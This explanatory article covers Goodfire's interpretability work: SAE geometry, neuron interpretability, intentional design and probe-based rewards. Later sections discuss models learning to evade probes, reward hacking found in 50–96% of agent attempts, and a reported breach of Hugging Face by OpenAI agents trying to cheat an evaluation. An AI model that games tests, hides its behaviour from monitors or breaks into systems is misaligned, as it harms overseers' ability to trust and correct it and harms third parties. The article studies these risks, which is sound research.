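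An SAE could represent a curved shape neatly in two ways. A small, fixed group of features could combine to reach every point on it, or each feature could cover its own stretch, such as one feature per day. The researchers trained five kinds of SAE on Llama and found a messy mixture of the two, which they call dilution. On the curve for years, some features tracked the final digit, becoming active every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Someone looking at just one of these features wouldn't guess that it belonged to a timeline. Goodfire's companion post, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, compares this to the proverb of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant.

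The researchers could recover some shapes afterwards by grouping features that tended to be active together or to exclude one another. They found shapes for colours, temperature and political bias, and one they hadn't looked for, which tracks uncertainty in scientific measurements. But the grouping is unreliable because many features belong to several shapes, and Bhalla and colleagues call it "a workaround, not a solution".

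The geometry is also relevant to the steering problems Ember users had, because steering in a straight line from Monday to Friday misses the days in between. If the days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of that line is only 0.22 from the centre. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that steering along the curve kept the model's outputs close to its natural behaviour, while steering in a straight line made them less natural.

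The researchers then ran the experiment in reverse, searching for edits that would move the model's outputs naturally from day to day, without using the shape of the activations. The resulting path still followed the curve, with an R² of 0.77 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.23 for the straight line. This is good evidence that the curve matters to the model's behavior, at least for weekdays. It is much less clear what curve an engineer should follow to make a model more honest or polite.

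In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), John Hewitt of Columbia University makes a broader case against straight directions. He trained one steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths, and pairs of vectors that each steered well for one task but, when added together, steered for an unrelated one. He built these vectors deliberately, so they don't show how often ordinary steering goes wrong, but they do show that an edit's effect can change completely with its size. This supports Goodfire's doubts about straight directions but doesn't guarantee that steering along curves is safe. Hewitt advises testing every intervention thoroughly.

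### Back to neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was detecting a V shape common to cat faces and the fronts of cars, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review.

Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019 in the same image model, InceptionV1. The circuit seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons to save space. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons should recover it from that combination, but Cammarata says none do.

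Early researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons to be easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack unrelated concepts together.

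This is strong evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons made the last layer unreadable, but weaker evidence about the original network, because the readable one has a different architecture. Cammarata also retrained the original design and found that its least legible neurons had expanded to cover neighbouring concepts, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. In a language model, for example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

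Cammarata's evidence for language models was preliminary. He treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, though he warned that the figure depends on the chosen thresholds. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. That criticism is fair for language models, and Cammarata himself called the essay a working hypothesis, but it gives too little credit to the experiments on InceptionV1.

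Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected to the essay's claim that researchers can now understand most neurons. He wrote that they understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Both claims can be true, since a label for every neuron would still not explain how millions of them work together. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, responding to the essay's optimism about the field, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. According to Newsroom America, Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. He promised technical results on modern language models.

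In November, Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons (the experts). When they set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero for every token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

The 7.8% figure leaves out the "shared expert", a block that processes every token, which Goodfire had not touched, as inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. With that block included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. However, ranking all the neurons together brought the share needed for the same loss down to 12%, so most activations were still dispensable. The same study then tested 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000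 to 286,000. Explaining a prediction neuron by neuron would therefore involve about twenty times as many neurons in the largest model as in the smallest.

Tigges and colleagues next studied what the strong activations do. They traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped these circuits into "modes", or distinct jobs. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest. One neuron mainly handled Colorado and only rarely tornadoes. The researchers included random directions in the activations as baselines, because a low number of modes would mean little if any direction scored as well.

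They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell text that activates the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these back after removing the neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- A model wrote new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

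The simulation is the most convincing of these tests for everyday use, because the description has to replace the neuron. Telling relevant text from random text is much easier, since even a vague description would often be enough.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer testingthewaters questioned how far such results generalise. Interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected, so the choice of test text matters a lot. The writer suggests trying jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that the model must learn on the spot, and checking whether an explanation predicts more than reading the prompt would. This is a good objection to using the descriptions for safety, but it doesn't undermine the findings on ordinary text. Goodfire had not replied in the comments on either LessWrong post.

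Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme have found some support for the neuron view. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama responds both to a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. (Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire.)

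### Where the approaches conflict

Goodfire's researchers still disagree about superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues allow for it when they split the weights, and Bhalla and colleagues assume a network overlaps whole curved shapes. Cammarata thinks the famous examples of superposition were mistakes. These positions are partly compatible, because a network can have readable neurons and still overlap concepts in the activations that pass between its layers.

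According to The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam expects to need all three approaches. He would use geometric methods for the residual stream (the running total of activations that every layer reads and adds to), study neurons as they are, and save parameter decomposition for attention. The evidence fits this division quite well. Each attention layer in a language model contains several parallel units called heads, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that single jobs, such as looking back at the previous token, were spread across several heads. Breaking the layer into heads would therefore miss such a job, but parameter decomposition can find it by breaking the layer's weights into parts.

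The harder disagreement is about what counts as proof. Goodfire's neuron test removes all the weak activations at once. The parameter researchers consider this kind of test too easy, because two components can push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both changes nothing even though removing either one would. Their six-part explanation of "her" failed badly against an adversary despite passing the easier test. The 2.9% result therefore shows that the strong activations are nearly enough to reproduce the model's predictions, but not that the weak ones do nothing. A small rise in loss can also be significant. In the 67-million-parameter model, a 4.8% rise was equivalent to losing almost three-quarters of the training. Letting an adversary choose which weak activations to remove would be a much better test of whether neurons are as clean as Cammarata hopes.

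## Can interpretability guide training and still serve as a check on the model?

Most interpretability research examines a model after training, but Goodfire's intentional design uses interpretability during training. McGrath, the company's chief scientist, described the idea in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026. Developers usually train a model, test it, adjust the data or the scoring, and train again, without knowing beforehand what each change will teach the model. McGrath wants to see what a piece of training data is about to teach the model and accept or reject each lesson separately.

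### Choosing what a model learns

McGrath's example is a text in which the model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic, but it also makes the model talk like a pirate all the time, and it can't produce one effect without the other.

To pull the two apart, McGrath starts from the gradient, which training computes at every step to find the small change that would most reduce the model's error. Write $g_t$ for that direction of change in the activations at token $t$. As before, $d_i$ is the direction of SAE feature $i$, and $z_{i,t}$ is the feature's strength at that token. Over a text of $T$ tokens, the feature's share in the lesson is:

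$$a_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{i,t}\,(d_i\cdot g_t)$$

In a toy example with a single token, an arithmetic feature has direction (1, 0) and strength 3, and a pirate feature has direction (0, 1) and strength 2. If $g$ is (0.2, 0.5), arithmetic scores 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and pirate talk scores 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, so training on this token mostly teaches pirate talk. When McGrath did this calculation for the real text, the list of features also included encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So", which nobody had meant to teach.

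Because the features have plain-language labels, a person could ask the model to stop talking like a pirate, and software could work out which features to leave out of the update. McGrath imagines that a language model with a written set of principles might eventually make this choice for every training example. He admits that developers could solve the pirate problem more simply, for instance by generating arithmetic texts in ordinary English. The method would be more valuable for side effects that nobody thought to look for.

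McGrath says that trying to reject a lesson by deleting its direction from the update, which would turn (0.2, 0.5) into (0.2, 0), eventually fails. The texts are still full of pirate talk, so learning to produce it still reduces the model's errors, and training leads to the same behaviour by another route. His principle is "not fighting backprop", short for backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients.

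Preventative steering, one of the methods he lists as an inspiration, is an example of this. Developers add the unwanted direction to the model's activations during training. Because the steering already produces the pirate style, training puts little pressure on the weights to produce it. When the developers stop adding the direction, the model should do arithmetic in ordinary English.

McGrath says Goodfire's techniques can so far shape only relatively simple behaviours. In September 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) described a related project that used Ai2's openly published data and code for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and tested targeted fixes.

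### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

The first result Goodfire released under the name intentional design was less ambitious. *Features as Rewards*, also from February 2026, introduced reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. RLFR changes only where the score comes from and doesn't split up the update as in the pirate example.

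Goodfire wanted to reduce hallucinations, false claims a model presents as fact. A computer can easily score answers in mathematics or programming, but checking a biography requires an expert or a language model that can search the web, and training needs a very large number of checks. Earlier research had found that a model's activations often contain signs that a claim is false even when the model states it confidently. Goodfire used probes to turn those signs into a score.

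The researchers worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters. They gave it prompts that call for long, factual answers in fields such as medicine, law and history. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled the claims as true or false and sample corrections as good or bad, and the researchers trained probes to predict these labels. The system then works in four steps:

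1. One probe picks out the factual claims in Gemma's answer.
2. Another probe estimates whether each claim is false.
3. When that probe flags a claim, Gemma writes several possible responses. Each one either corrects the claim or retracts it, admitting that it may be wrong.
4. Two further probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, score the responses, and training rewards Gemma accordingly.

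In one hand-picked example, Gemma wrote that Babe Ruth won 12 World Series titles, then added "actually, let me check that" and gave the right number, seven.

A probe for correctness doesn't measure writing quality, so the researchers also used the original Gemma to score each response for legibility and relevance, then multiplied the three scores together. A response with a probe score of 0.9 but a relevance score of zero therefore scored zero overall. Because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, they also steered training towards a mix of 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

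Probes made the scoring about 90 times cheaper. Over the first 300 training steps it cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. (Goodfire's blog post puts the whole run of about 360 steps at roughly $2,500, which is hard to reconcile with the higher figure.)

On 999 prompts that Goodfire had kept out of training, the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers, 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer errors, 35 because Gemma wrote more carefully after a correction appeared in its answer, and 13 because the system corrected or retracted the false claims themselves. The table separates the effect of training from the effect of the help at run time.

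| Setup | Fall in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Original model, with probes and corrections inserted as it writes | 31% |
| Trained model, with corrections made separately from the answer | 31% |
| Trained model, with probes and corrections inserted as it writes | 57% |
| The same, with the best of 32 responses chosen each time | 58% |

The run-time system therefore achieves more than half of the headline figure without any training. The trained model on its own produces a fall of only 10%. Training helps more in combination with the run-time system, where it adds 26 percentage points, partly because Gemma has learned to write better corrections.

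Gemini labelled the training data and graded these results in much the same way, so any consistent mistakes in its fact-checking would affect both. The researchers also audited the grading by hand. Answers with inserted corrections contained about 59 checkable claims on average instead of 64, so a little of the improvement may come from making fewer claims.

Goodfire reported no loss on standard benchmarks. Nine of the ten scores changed by a point or less, and the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The mathematics results are not very informative. The original Gemma scored only 23.3 on the MATH benchmark in Goodfire's setup, compared with a published score of 83.8, so the test could have missed damage to the model's mathematical ability.

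### Would the model learn to fool the probe?

Many AI safety researchers distrust any training on an interpretability signal, and some call it "the most forbidden technique". Suppose a developer has a probe for deception and penalises the model whenever the probe flags it. The model could become honest, or it could keep deceiving and represent the deception in a form the probe can't detect. Both outcomes would earn the same reward, but in the second the developer could no longer use the probe to catch the deception.

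McGrath agrees that naive versions of the idea fail in this way, particularly when the gradient passes through the probe. Training then computes how to change each weight to improve the probe's reading, which may be easier to do by moving the activations than by changing the behaviour.

RLFR avoids this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma during training. The model being trained writes a correction, the copy processes the text, and the probes read the copy's activations, not the trained model's. Because the copy's weights never change, the model being trained can raise its score only by writing different text.

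Text can still be wrong and get a good score. For example, one failed correction scored 0.785 out of 1. But Gemini's checks showed that the share of successful corrections rose during training, so the model was mostly learning the intended behaviour.

Goodfire then tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. It used them to choose the best of 32 responses, reading the activations first from the original model and then from the trained one. The chosen responses succeeded about equally often in both cases. The probe that flags false claims also remained useful. It caught 56% of false claims, and 85% of the claims it flagged were false. The second result is weaker evidence, because that probe never supplied the reward, so training put less pressure on the model to evade it.

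The frozen copy has therefore passed a test, but only for one behaviour in a fairly small model. Goodfire compared the two sources of activations on a single training run, and the researchers accept that more training could teach a model to evade the probes. This defence also suits hallucination unusually well, because the original Gemma already has the knowledge the probes draw on. If a model acquired a hidden aim during training, the frozen copy wouldn't share it, and a probe on the copy could detect the aim only if the aim showed in the text.

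A separate objection applies even if the probe keeps working. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei proposed using interpretability as a test set, to examine a model independently after training. A tool that had already shaped the model would reveal little about it in such a test, just as an exam reveals little about students who have practised on the same questions.

McGrath proposes using different tools to guide training and to check the finished model. Training tools have to run constantly, so they need to use little compute, as SAEs and parameter decomposition do. The final check happens only once and can use slower, more compute-intensive methods. For this he suggests activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model.

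Goodfire has not shown that this works, and McGrath calls all such solutions "currently hypothetical". He also sees a limit to how different the tools can be, because the most successful ones so far share an assumption about how networks store concepts. A model that escaped one might therefore escape the others. RLFR doesn't test the idea, because Goodfire used the same probes during and after training. Its independent check was Gemini with a search engine, which can verify facts such as how many titles Babe Ruth won, but not a model's intentions.

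### Monitoring for reward hacking

A developer can also use a probe to monitor training without rewarding the model based on the probe's readings. Goodfire's September 2026 research applied this approach to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Two months earlier, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

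Goodfire tested three of the most capable open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for AI agents. It found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. Goodfire defined reward hacking broadly, including reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently. Most of these attempts were probably far less serious than the Hugging Face attack.

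To find a signal for cheating, Goodfire took simple, synthetic coding examples and compared the average activations for two groups:

$$d=\bar h_{\text{cheating}}-\bar h_{\text{honest}}$$

If the averages were (2, 5) and (2, 1), $d$ would be (0, 4), and activity in the second position would suggest cheating. A direction found this way might only reflect some quirk of the examples, so Goodfire searched ordinary internet text for passages that activated it strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another described an image model that hid information in its output so that it could cheat later. Neither passage is a coding exercise, which suggests that the direction represents something like gaming a measure in general.

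Goodfire reports that its probes detect this signal "quite effectively", catch cases that monitors reading the model's chain of thought miss, and generalize well beyond their training data. Its summary of the findings gives no figures for these claims. The false-alarm rate is especially important at the scale Goodfire has in mind, since it mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. If almost all of those were honest, wrongly flagging one in a thousand would produce about 480,000 false alarms. Cost is less of a concern, since probes were already far cheaper than large language models at Rakuten.

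Goodfire suggests using the monitors to pause a run when cheating starts, and to find broken or impossible tasks so developers can fix them before training continues. This puts much less pressure on the probe than a direct reward would, but some remains. A developer who keeps changing the training until the alarms stop could still end up with a model that cheats in ways the probe misses.

### Goodfire inside OpenAI

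Goodfire had promised in April 2025 to work with frontier model developers, and its most prominent arrangement of this kind came 19 months later. OpenAI's staff spent the summer of 2026 trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. During that time, according to The Information, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times about a possible acquisition or partnership. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, who used to work at OpenAI.

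The reported price of over $5 billion was at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without a sale.

The two companies agreed to work together instead. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would place staff inside OpenAI. The others were Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which all specialise in evaluating AI systems. OpenAI said the assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on each project's needs. These include versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

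Goodfire's researchers will use their company's platform to study the insides of OpenAI's models. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said the main objective was "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". It said the findings were primarily for its own researchers, who would use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish what it learns "as the collaboration progresses".

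Two of the other assessors have terms closer to those of an outside inspection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain publicly how any limits affected its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week independent review of OpenAI's alignment tests, with results for both the company and the public.

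Critics think OpenAI's whole programme is too restrictive. In September, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

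Mowshowitz welcomed the extra help with interpretability but thought Goodfire's part looked "a lot like" contract work. That description is fair, because Goodfire's job is to help OpenAI train better models, and a company that helps repair a training run is poorly placed to judge the result impartially. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in showing that its platform works, and it recently discussed a sale to the company whose models it will examine. It kept some independence by refusing the sale and promising to publish. But the public will learn more about whether OpenAI's models are safe from Apollo, METR and Transluce, if they get enough access. McGrath's proposal to separate the tools for training from the tools for testing would be more convincing if different organisations held them.
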